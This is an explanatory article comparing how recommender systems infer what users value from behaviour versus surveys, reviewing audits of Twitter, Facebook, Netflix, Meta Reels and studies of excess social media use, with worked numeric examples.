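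Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the timing of visits reveals both taste lists. They assume that the two effects fade at different speeds and that the platform already knows the items' features. Sessions must vary enough to cover every dimension of taste, and there must be at least one short interval in which the user would see the same items whenever they arrived. What the user sees must also not depend on when they visited before. Most personalised feeds would break the last condition, because they update after each visit.

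The tests used artificial data generated by the model itself, with 1,000 items and one user at a time. The method recovered the tastes well when the speeds were 4 and 1, and very badly when they were equal. Recommending items by the method's estimate of the user's considered tastes gave the highest utility possible in the set-up. Recommending by the sum of both taste lists, which stood in for engagement, gave little more than half that utility, even when the lists conflicted only slightly.

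These results show that the estimation works if the model is true and data are plentiful. In the test of different speeds, each estimate used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 sessions. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling similar users, but this would again pull people with unusual tastes towards the average of their group.

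### Habit and the lack of alternatives

The proof identifies one effect that fades quickly and one that fades slowly. Calling the slow one "utility" requires a further assumption about psychology, and the obvious objection is that the effect could also be habit. Suppose a session triggers 0.4 later visits through the slow effect for each of two users. For one user, all 0.4 come from value. For the other, 0.1 come from value and 0.3 from a habit that fades at the same speed. Their visits have the same pattern, so the method gives both the same estimate.

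Habit distorts the ranking when some content is more habit-forming than the rest. If every session strengthened the habit equally, it would do little harm, because all items' scores would rise equally. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addictive use out of their model, and concede that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their goals. They still expect the method to be a better guide than engagement on average, citing evidence that utility and retention tend to go together.

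A simulation shows how the correlation could fail. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis et al., 2026) models users who partly plan ahead and partly repeat whatever has been rewarding before. Each type of user was run 200 times for 100,000 steps. With a recommender that maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly settled into overuse, despite the later harm to them. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left for healthier activities. In this simulation, the users harmed by the platform would therefore return most often. Because the researchers built habit into the simulated users, the result shows that this can happen, but not how common it is.

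People also return to an app because their alternatives are poor. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, with v̄ = 3, q = 0.75 and p = 0.9, a person whose alternative is worth 1 per item stays away from the app, while someone whose alternative is worth 0.5 keeps returning to the same feed and gains 5.5 per visit. Those visits show that the app leaves the returning user better off than the alternative would. But that advantage may be large because the alternative is poor, so the visits don't show that the feed is good or that it contains the best items the platform could have offered.

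A constant lack of alternatives would mostly affect the base rate μ and not the ranking. Changing circumstances are harder to handle. A student who watches cookery videos during the holidays, when they have more time to return, will seem to value cookery. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a base rate that varies over time, which could account for seasons but probably not for one person's illness or new job.

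Staying away is ambiguous too. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also links visit rates to utility, but in its model long consumption uses up a person's interest, so visits can become rarer even when the recommendations are good. The person who fixed the tap after one video has no reason to return either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform targeting the number of daily users could raise it by making each session more moreish.

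### The case for trusting behaviour

This does not make stated wishes a better guide in general. A co-author of *Recommendation and Temptation* ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as the first DVD of a Netflix subscription and returned it unwatched four months later. The order expressed an aspiration, and a recommender that took it at face value would have kept suggesting long, serious films to someone who wasn't going to watch them. The co-author eventually watched the film on a 15-hour flight.

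A recommendation that nobody takes up also does nobody any good. Anwar and colleagues therefore rank items by

P × u + (1 − P) × (value of the alternative)

where P is the probability that the user chooses the item over the alternative. Suppose a documentary is worth 3 and the user would choose it 10% of the time, while a light science programme is worth 2 and the user would choose it 60% of the time. If the alternative is worth 0.5, recommending the documentary yields 0.75 and the science programme 1.4. If the user should be revising for an exam and the alternative is worth 4, the documentary yields 3.9 and the programme 2.8, because the documentary is less likely to keep the user from revising.

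Anwar and colleagues tested this rule on 1,000 simulated users with 250 items. When the platform's items were better than the alternatives on average, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings, and ranking by temptation alone beat ranking by true value alone, because the tempting items kept people away from something worse. When the alternatives were better, click-based ranking mainly reduced the value users got. The combined rule did best in both cases. It requires the probability that a user will choose each item, so even a designer who rejects revealed preference has to study behaviour to use it.

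Platforms also have far more behavioural data than survey answers. MovieLens asked users for an expected rating 3,004,020 times and got 28,457 responses, less than 1%, and 19,182 users never responded. A biased signal with a lot of data can be more accurate than an unbiased one with little. For example, if the noise in each survey answer has a standard deviation of 2, a platform needs more than 16 answers about an item before their average is more accurate than a behavioural estimate that is precise but off by 0.5.

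Behaviour is harder to fake than stated preferences, since watching a two-hour film takes two hours and claiming to like it takes almost no effort. But people who know that a feed learns from them may still act to influence what it shows them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models users whose deliberate part decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive part decides for how long. These users can steer the feed only by turning down items they would have liked somewhat, which is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead. Their refusals then reflect how they want to shape the feed as well as what they think of the item.

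The two-part models also face a philosophical objection. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate part's preferences are the person's actual ones. But someone who laughs at silly videos all evening and disapproves the next morning has two opinions, and it isn't obvious that the later one should always take priority. If utility means enjoyment at the time, some of the viewing that these models count as a loss may be a gain. The case for revealed preference is strongest under that definition and weakest if utility means considered approval or long-term benefit.

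Defenders of relying on behaviour can also point out that it includes more than clicking and scrolling. People set time limits, unfollow accounts and delete apps, and these actions are more likely to be deliberate. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching whether more users choose to add breaks to their feeds as a platform optimises for engagement. If they do, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off. However, such actions are rare, so they too provide sparse feedback.

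### Inferring motives from a wider record

With language models, researchers can look for motives in a much wider range of behaviour than one app records. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, describe a system that starts from records such as chat logs or screenshots of a person's computer use. A language model first writes plain observations, such as that the user abandoned an outline and began a new one. It then groups observations that conflict or recur, proposes a motive for each group, and repeats the process on those motives to find broader ones. Each observation can belong to several groups. Zhao and colleagues argue that asking people what motivates them isn't enough, because they often struggle to say.

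People rated the system's conclusions as much deeper than those of an earlier method, at 1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3. Accuracy was lower, at 1.30 against 1.72, so the deeper conclusions may have been somewhat less reliable. The researchers also observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and had an AI assistant propose actions based on the inferred motives. These actions met the participants' underlying needs significantly better than the comparison system's actions did, and were as useful in the short term.

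The system was built for personal assistants, though Zhao and colleagues suggest feed curation as another use. A wider record of Ben's behaviour could help show what he values, since he might spend his evenings on gossip videos and his lunch breaks searching for ways to block them. But the record could still be ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, a user who juggles administrative tasks might be taking on too much or putting off more important work, depending on which other observations the system considers. The researchers had to ask people whether the system's inferences were right.

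## How large is the gap when researchers measure it?

Behaviour doesn't reveal what people value unless somebody assumes how the two are connected, so researchers who want to measure the gap compare a system's choices with other evidence. That evidence isn't latent utility either. If s is the substitute that a study uses, then

û − s = (û − u) + (u − s)

and the measured gap combines the real gap with the substitute's own error. Someone who claims to want serious news but wouldn't get much out of it makes the gap look larger than it is.

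### What can stand in for utility

The most common substitute is stated preference. A researcher shows someone a post and asks whether they want to see more like it. Researchers can ask about posts the system left out as well as those it showed. But the answers may reflect aspiration, as when someone orders *Lawrence of Arabia* and returns it unwatched. People asked about a film or a long article also answer before they know how good it is.

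When users judge afterwards whether an evening on an app was time well spent, they take the outcome into account. But they usually judge a whole session, so researchers can't tell which posts made the session worse, and users who are tired or feel guilty may judge it harshly.

Willingness to pay expresses value in money, and people have a reason to answer honestly if the researcher actually charges them. It works better for valuing a whole app than a single post, and it depends partly on how much money people have.

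Wellbeing after people change how much they use an app is the closest measure of long-term benefit. When researchers randomly assign people to cut down on an app, they can be fairly sure that the app caused any difference in wellbeing. But they learn little about ranking from these experiments, because people who give up an app lose its good recommendations along with its bad ones.

Several of the studies compare two feeds, so they report how much better one is than the other, not how good either is. If people prefer a chronological feed to the algorithm's, the utility loss is at least the difference between the two. If they prefer the algorithm's, the loss could still be large, because some other feed might be much better than both.

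### Twitter's feed against its users' ratings

The most direct test is a 2023 audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed while hiding the page from them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They left out advertisements, mixed the two sets in random order and asked participants the same questions about each tweet. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, and they could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

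The table gives the average for the algorithm's tweets minus the average for the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Both differences in stated preference are statistically significant, but the overall one is tiny. If ratings were normally distributed, a difference of 0.06 would mean that users rate a random tweet from the algorithm higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, they would do so about 45% of the time. Since users rated the algorithm's political tweets lower but its tweets overall slightly higher, it probably did better than the chronological feed on other subjects.

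Random noise in the answers would bring these figures closer to zero. If half the variance in the ratings came from inattention or passing mood, a true difference of 0.085 would be measured as 0.06, and one of −0.25 as −0.18. Such noise can't reverse a preference between the feeds, so it doesn't explain the negative result for politics.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. The algorithm did well by the platform's measure, but users rated its tweets little better than the chronological ones, and its political tweets worse. The tweets it chose were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers with a lower opinion of the other side. Readers reported more happiness as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety.

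### Ranking by what people asked for

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 based on the user's answer and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed therefore had the highest possible average rating for any ten tweets from that pool.

This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, and readers felt happier. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The hostility that disappeared was mostly aimed at the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

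If utility means what users say they want, the missing tweets from political opponents don't harm the user, though their absence may harm society. The side effect also seems avoidable. Many tweets get the same score on a three-point scale, and when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, they greatly reduced that hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

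The pool was very small for a test of ranking. A platform can choose from thousands of tweets, including civil ones from opponents, but the algorithm had already selected about half of these twenty for engagement. The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm first showed them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey: 53% were under 35, compared with 33% in the survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. They also had to consider every tweet, though they would normally have scrolled past many.

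Twitter has changed a great deal since the audit. It became X in July 2023, and it now ranks posts with a newer model and gives replies less weight (see the first section). The audit is good evidence about the algorithm of early 2023, but someone would have to repeat it to find out whether users still give lower ratings to the political posts X selects.

### Two rankings on Facebook

Facebook ranks both posts and possible new friends, which allows a different comparison. People scroll through posts quickly but tend to think before they add a friend. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) predicted that an algorithm would pick up more unintended bias from the quick behaviour, and they looked for a preference for people of one's own group.

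In the United States, 662 users shared their screens on a video call and rated each post by a person among the first 60 items in their Facebook News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). Interviewers noted each poster's apparent race without telling users that the study concerned race. Facebook tended to rank posts higher when users rated them higher, but among posts that users rated equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, the difference was 1.11 places.

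A shift of one place in 60 was enough to put the least wanted quarter of posts by friends of the user's own race about level with the next quarter of posts by other friends. So a large increase in how much users wanted a post seems to have raised it by only about one place. This may be partly because all 60 posts had already ranked above many others, which would weaken any correlation within the list.

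The users' own ratings showed no such favouritism. For 104 of them, Agan and colleagues could compare ratings, ranking and behaviour:

| Ten posts per user | Share from the user's own racial group |
|---|---|
| Those the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| Those at the top of the News Feed | 50.5% |
| Those the user had most recently reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

Facebook's ranking fell between what users said and what they did, as we would expect of an algorithm that learns from behaviour. The last row overstates the bias in behaviour, because people can only react to posts that a biased feed shows them.

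The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions, and the American data rule out an effect larger than about 0.19 places. This fits the prediction, but the two tests differed, because users rated friend suggestions by how familiar they were with the person, not by how much they wanted to add them.

An experiment on film choices gives partial support. The researchers attached random names to film recommendations and hurried some of the 981 participants. Participants favoured recommendations under names that matched their own race and gender by 3.1 percentage points when hurried and by 1.4 when not. In a second experiment with 753 white men, neither group showed a significant preference, and the hurried group's was slightly smaller. In both experiments, algorithms trained on hurried choices still showed more bias than those trained on unhurried ones.

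On Facebook, ranking by stated preference would have shown people more posts from other racial and religious groups, while on Twitter it removed posts from political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, not only in quick reactions. If so, a feed based on users' considered preferences would reduce some kinds of division and deepen others.

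### Labels and coins

A few datasets record both a user's feedback and a separate label for what the user thought. Xu, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling*, examined one such dataset, Reasoner, which has 1,000 users and about 20,000 interactions. They counted ratings of 4 or more as positive and the rest as negative, then compared them with labels of "like" or "unlike". Users had liked a large proportion of the items with negative feedback and disliked some of those with positive feedback.

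Xu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to influences such as the earlier recommender, but the cut-off at 4 could explain much of it more simply. It counts a three-star rating as a dislike, though someone who gives a film three stars may well have liked it. Researchers often convert ratings this way, so the result is a useful warning about their test data, but it is weak evidence of how far behaviour on a platform departs from preference. Meta has checked its own behavioural rules for guessing users' interests against survey answers, as covered in "How far can a few explicit answers correct the estimate?".

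In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) measured both kinds of preference in young American adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to sources that the rating service NewsGuard judged reliable, but reacted to reliable and unreliable sources about equally.

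This doesn't show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded people without one. They excluded only four, and 34 others had a gap, but the definition was easy to meet because a person only had to react to a low-quality post of a kind to which they had given one coin or none. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts would be 1.25 each, so giving one coin is a weak sign of rejection. People also assigned the coins according to an ideal and with more time to think, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two tasks.

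In interviews, the same 20 people arranged feeds for an imaginary user from a pool of 15 posts. Their feeds were less similar to a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds were. Unlike the reranked Twitter feed, they had about as wide a political mix as the engagement ranking. People may be more open to opposing views when choosing for somebody else, and Kim and colleagues had included a range of views in the pool. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, so the comparison leaves out any improvement from personalisation.

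### How much use do people regret?

Researchers can also measure the gap by estimating how much time people would spend on an app if they could stick to their own plans. The best-known estimate comes from an experiment that the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022) and revisited in a policy paper, *Digital addiction* (2026). In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed a phone app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

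The experiment measured habit and self-control separately. To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less.

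As a measure of self-control, some participants could set daily limits on their own future use. Although someone who expects to choose well has no reason to restrict their future choices, 89% set limits without being paid to, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model in which temptation increases use today, which then increases later use through habit. They estimated that participants would have used the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, without self-control problems. That is about twice the drop that the limits produced, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. The estimated effect also varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

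Several features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the estimate. It took place early in the pandemic, when people were using screens more, though participants felt much the same about their phone use as in 2019. The researchers recruited through Facebook adverts, but weighting the sample to match the American population raised the estimate. They also guided people through setting the limits, which probably made the limits more effective than similar tools that people have to find for themselves. Short videos have become far more common since the experiment.

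People still get some value from time they would rather have spent elsewhere. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from excess use at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 28 cents per excess hour. The loss is presumably low because people would cut the minutes they value least. Scaled up to American social media users, it comes to about $20 billion a year. Estimates of a single platform's net value to American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. By these figures, people can use social media much more than they would like and still be better off with it than without it.

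The effects on wellbeing were small too. Participants paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an overall index, mainly because they could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. In related experiments, giving up Facebook for four weeks improved a similar index by 0.09, and giving up Facebook or Instagram for five more weeks improved another by about 0.05.

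### Later evidence on self-control

No direct replication of the 31% seems to have appeared, but later studies have tested parts of the argument. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026) reports a trial of an app that helps people control their phone use. Participants spent about 29 fewer minutes a day on the app they found most problematic. Their problematic social media use did not fall significantly, although they felt that their phone use in general had become less of a problem. The drop in minutes is similar to the effect of the limits, which supports the finding that people will accept help to use their phones less.

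None of this isolates the recommender's effect, since people can also lose track of time in a web browser. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) comes closer, with an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Researchers paid some users to turn off personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Afterwards, those who had turned off personalisation used Douyin less than the control group, thought worse of it and reported working or studying more efficiently. Personalisation therefore seems to sustain some use that people later judge unfavourably. However, those who had stopped using Douyin went back to their usual level of use, and their mental health was worse than the control group's.

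In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2026) estimates the cost of poor self-control on an app that sells dramas in one-minute episodes. The data cover 11,512 American viewers of the app's most popular series, which has 80 episodes. Viewers unlock episodes with tokens, which they buy in packs. The $4.99 pack unlocks about eight episodes at 62 cents each, and the $29.99 pack unlocks about 82 at 37 cents each. Someone who keeps buying the small pack may be failing to stop as planned, or may be trying the series before committing to it.

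To separate the two, Bao calculated how much viewers would have saved on average if they had bought a larger pack the first time they bought a small one in a given stretch of the series. Buying the $9.99 pack would have saved money in three of seven stretches, by $0.20, $0.30 and $2.62, and cost more in the other four. Bao calls this strong evidence of self-control problems, but it looks modest.

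In Bao's full model, the average viewer's net benefit is −$0.25, while the platform earns $5.32. Removing the $4.99 pack would raise the viewer's net benefit to $0.21 and lower the platform's earnings to $4.01. Bao assumes that viewers don't foresee their own temptation, and a drama built on cliffhangers may be harder to stop watching than most feeds. Bao calls an extrapolation to TikTok a "fun exercise".

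### Where personalisation looks good

Other measurements suggest that recommenders provide a lot of what people want. The June 2026 version of *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates how much less people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. Viewing would fall by 4% with matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about a decade earlier, by 12% with the same popular titles for everyone, and by 16% with random titles. The model draws on data from two million users and about 7,000 titles. Its predictions of how viewers switch between kinds of title correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment.

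People are more likely to watch titles that Netflix recommends to them. In the study, about 51% of the difference arises because these viewers were already more inclined to watch the title. Another 42% arises because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix recommends the title to than on others, and only 7% comes from an effect it would have on anyone. The largest gains went to titles of middling popularity, which appeal to a sizeable but specific audience.

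These results all measure viewing, and the study makes no precise claims about value to users. A system that was very good at finding what tempts each person would produce the same pattern. Still, Netflix viewers have chosen to pay for the service, and the case for relying on revealed preference is stronger when someone chooses a film for the evening than when they react quickly to a tweet.

In shopping, researchers can measure benefits to users in money. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised product rankings brought shoppers substantial but unevenly distributed benefits compared with a list of bestsellers. That estimate also treats what people buy as evidence of what they value, but shoppers have more reason to think before choosing because they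 have to pay.

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest social media users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an article on the poll, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. An equally possible explanation is that people who like the algorithm use social media more. Age may also contribute, since Sky TG24 reports that it is strongly linked to the preference for chronological feeds.

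Heavy users' preference for the algorithm is some evidence that it doesn't merely trap them, though a person can like a feed and still wish to spend less time on it. The poll also helps explain why participants in the Twitter audit leaned slightly towards the algorithm, since the audit included only people who used the site at least a few times a week. People who dislike algorithmic feeds may use them less and so leave less data. If so, a platform learns mostly from people its feed already suits.

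### The measurements compared

These results can't be averaged into one figure because they use different units and comparisons. The gap is clearest for political tweets and time spent, but the algorithm does slightly better for tweets in general. No study measured the full utility loss, which would require knowing how much people would value the best items their feed left out. The reranked Twitter feed came closest, but it had only about twenty tweets to choose from.

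| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Users' ratings of tweets chosen by the algorithm | Their ratings of chronological tweets | +0.06 standard deviations overall, −0.18 for political tweets |
| Agan and colleagues | News Feed position of posts by friends of the user's own group | Position of equally wanted posts by other friends | 1.19 places higher in the US, 1.11 in India |
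| Xu and colleagues | Ratings below 4 | Labels of "like" or "unlike" | Users liked a large proportion of the items |
| Kim and colleagues | Reactions to news posts within one minute | Coins given to similar posts | More coins for reliable sources, but no more reactions |
| Allcott and colleagues | Time on six kinds of app | Modelled time without self-control problems | 31%, or 48 minutes a day, too much |
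| Bao | Modelled net benefit of a paid drama app | No benefit or loss | −$0.25 per viewer |
| *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* | Viewing with Netflix's recommender | Modelled viewing with simpler recommenders | 4% to 16% less with the simpler ones |
| YouGov | Preference for algorithmic feeds | Preference for chronological feeds | 26% against 46% overall, 44% against 38% among the heaviest users |

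## How far can a few explicit answers correct the estimate?

A platform can ask people what they think of a video, but very few will answer. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the player on about 0.5% of views, and that fewer than 2% of the people who see the question respond. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches 200 videos a day answers less than once every 50 days on average. These answers are too few to rank a personal feed, but a platform can use them to interpret its far more plentiful behavioural data.

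### Predicting the answers people didn't give

The platform asks a small sample of users about particular items, fits a model that predicts their answers from behaviour, and applies the model to every user and item. Suppose 85% of people who finish a video and press "like" say they are satisfied, compared with 55% of those who finish it without pressing "like" and 15% of those who leave early. The ranking model has already predicted what a user will do with two new videos.

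| Video | Finishes and likes | Finishes only | Leaves early | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 50% | 40% | 42% |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 55% | 40.5% |

A feed that ranked by completion would put the first video well ahead, at 60% against 45%, even though the two videos have almost the same predicted satisfaction. Ten thousand answers, split evenly between the three groups, would typically estimate each group's satisfaction rate to within a percentage point, and the same three rates are used for every video in the catalogue.

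Real models use many more inputs, and platforms usually add the prediction to the ranking formula as another weighted term. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* were already using surveys about individual items. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* lists a related prediction that Instagram makes, the chance that a user will tap "Interested."

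The method replaces the error from using behaviour as a proxy for utility with the error from using answers as a proxy. That is probably a good trade, but having so few answers adds estimation error. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. In the earlier catalogue of 1,000 items, the item chosen using a perfect forecast would be 3.24 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.65 using a forecast with a correlation of 0.2.

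The correlation of 0.2 may understate how accurate the predictions are, since no model can predict a passing mood. If mood accounts for half the variance in the answers, the predictions' correlation with users' settled opinions is about 0.28. The 0.2 may also overstate how useful the predictions are. Some people give high marks to everything, and a model that has learned who they are will predict answers more accurately, but this doesn't improve the ranking of anyone's feed.

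To check for this, a platform would need several answers from the same person. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, found that TikTok had too few answers per user, so they tested their survey model against more behavioural data, by seeing whether it could rank the videos that each user had liked, shared, disliked or reported.

### One button with a known meaning

Some users tell a platform what they think without a survey, by pressing a button such as "see less often". Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use a button like this as an anchor, a strong signal whose relation to value the designer assumes is known. They represent value by a variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise. Because V can't be observed, the goal is to calculate the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did, and to rank items by that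 probability.

Suppose users press "see less often" on 2% of the items they don't value and on none of the items they do. If they press it on 0.6% of the items they click, then they don't value 0.6/2 = 30% of the clicked items and value the other 70%. But if they actually press it on only 1% of the items they don't value, the same data imply that they don't value 60% of those clicked and value only 40%.

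In general, if r is the press rate among items with some pattern of behaviour, s₀ is the rate for items of that kind that users don't value and s₁ is the rate for those they do, then

share valued = (s₀ − r)/(s₀ − s₁)

Accidental presses make s₁ positive. With s₀ = 2%, s₁ = 0.2% and r = 0.6%, the share rises from 70% to 78%.

The paper's theorem gives the conditions under which such a calculation has a single answer. For one pattern of behaviour b, let x be the share of all recommendations that show b and have value, and y the share that show b and have none. Then

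share with b and a press = s₁x + s₀y

share with b and no press = (1 − s₁)x + (1 − s₀)y

The platform can count both left-hand sides. If it also knows s₀ and s₁, it has two equations in two unknowns, which have exactly one solution as long as s₀ and s₁ differ. The first assumption is that they do differ, meaning that value changes the chance of a press whatever else the user did. By the theorem, the observed behaviour and the press rates then determine the probability of value for every combination of behaviours.

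Nobody observes V, so nobody observes the press rates either. Milli, Belli and Hardt therefore add two more assumptions. The first is that the press causes no other recorded behaviour, which is reasonable if it is usually the last thing a user does with an item. The rates then depend only on value and on whatever leads directly to a press, such as opening the item. The second is that a press is equally strong evidence about value whatever led up to it. The designer can then calculate the rates from the recorded data, the assumed meaning of a press, the overall share of items that users value, and how often users open items they do and don't value.

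The designer has to guess the overall share of items that users value. Suppose users press the button on 0.8% of all items and never on one they value. A designer who thinks they value 60% of items will calculate a press rate of 0.8%/0.4 = 2% on the items they don't value, while one who thinks they value 20% will get 0.8%/0.8 = 1%. These are the two rates in the example, so the designer's guess determines whether the result is 70% or 40%. Milli, Belli and Hardt say that the guess doesn't matter greatly because it only rescales the results. They are right about ranking in this simple case, because items with fewer presses come out as more valuable at either rate. The guess matters more if the platform adds the result to other terms in a score.

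### What the anchor showed on Twitter

Milli, Belli and Hardt applied the method to three days of data on the notifications that Twitter's algorithm sent to millions of users. They assumed that nobody pressed "see less often" on a notification they valued, and that users valued half of all notifications. Their first model treated all behaviours as independent of each other once value was known. It produced negative probabilities for almost every behaviour, and they replaced these with zeros. The formula above also gives a negative result if the assumed rate is too low. With r = 0.6% and s₀ = 0.5%, for example, the share valued is −20%, which shows that an assumption is wrong.

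The next model accounted for the fact that people must open a tweet before replying to it. The final one also let the chance of pressing "see less often" depend on whether the user opened or clicked the notification.

| Behaviour | Probability of value, without that link | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
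| Followed a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |

When the model left out the link between clicking and pressing the button, a click lowered the estimated probability that the user valued the notification from 0.5 to 0.32. People often need to look at a tweet before they know they don't want it, so they are more likely to press the button after a click. Suppose users press it on 3% of the worthless notifications they clicked, on 1% of the worthless ones they didn't click, and never on ones they value. If the press rate among clicked notifications is 1.2%, users valued 60% of them. A model that uses a single rate of 1.5% for all worthless notifications would estimate 20%.

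The final model also learned distinctions that people would be unlikely to write into a list of weights. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had entered by opening the notification (0.91), but weaker evidence if they clicked the notification while already in the app (0.64).

Nearly all the support for these results is that they look sensible. Milli, Belli and Hardt judged the models by whether each behaviour raised the probability of value and whether the order seemed right. They had an independent reason for adding the extra link, since people pressed the button more often after a click. But such a method should be able to detect when clicks are evidence against value, and this test counts that result as a fault. The paper suggests comparing the inferred values with survey answers but doesn't do so.

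For clicks and opens, the numbers come from the method's inputs, not from the anchor. How often users click notifications they do and don't value, together with the assumed share of notifications they value, already determines the probability that a clicked notification had value. To estimate these click rates, Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people clicked 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, then of every 100 chosen, the 50 without value would get 3.5 of the 10 clicks. The other 6.5 would go to valued ones, so 65% of the clicked notifications would have value. But an algorithm built to attract clicks would also produce this difference, regardless of whether users valued the notifications. The researchers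 warn that the estimate is rough for this reason.

The anchor corrects the estimate more for later behaviours, such as replies. The correction still depends on the few people who use the button, and on whether the designer picked the right button. Twitter users sometimes used "favourite" to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely, so it is a less reliable positive anchor than it seems.

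### Asking whether a video matches the user's interests

In January 2026 Meta described a survey model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day the company asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It converts the 1-to-5 answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. Meta had previously guessed interests with rules based on users' past engagement. Lv, Hogg and colleagues explain in an abstract in RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session* that such rules easily get caught in the feedback loop between what a system shows and what it learns.

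Of the videos that the old rules picked out as matches, users agreed with 48.3%. This is the rules' precision. Their recall, the share of all true matches that they found, was 45.4%. The new model raised precision to 63.2%, recall to 66.1%, and overall accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. Both sets of figures fit together only if about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches, so the results per 1,000 videos must have been roughly these:

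| Method | Videos picked as matches | Correct picks | Matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 369 | 178 | 215 |
| Survey model | 411 | 260 | 133 |

Someone who answered "no match" every time would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. Meta could not have discovered this from engagement data. The rules still had some value, since 48% is better than the 39% that random picks would achieve. The new model is much better, but it is still wrong about more than a third of its picks.

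Meta now ranks videos with a high predicted match slightly higher and those with a low one lower. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The rating changes are the most useful of these results because they come from new survey answers about the new feed.

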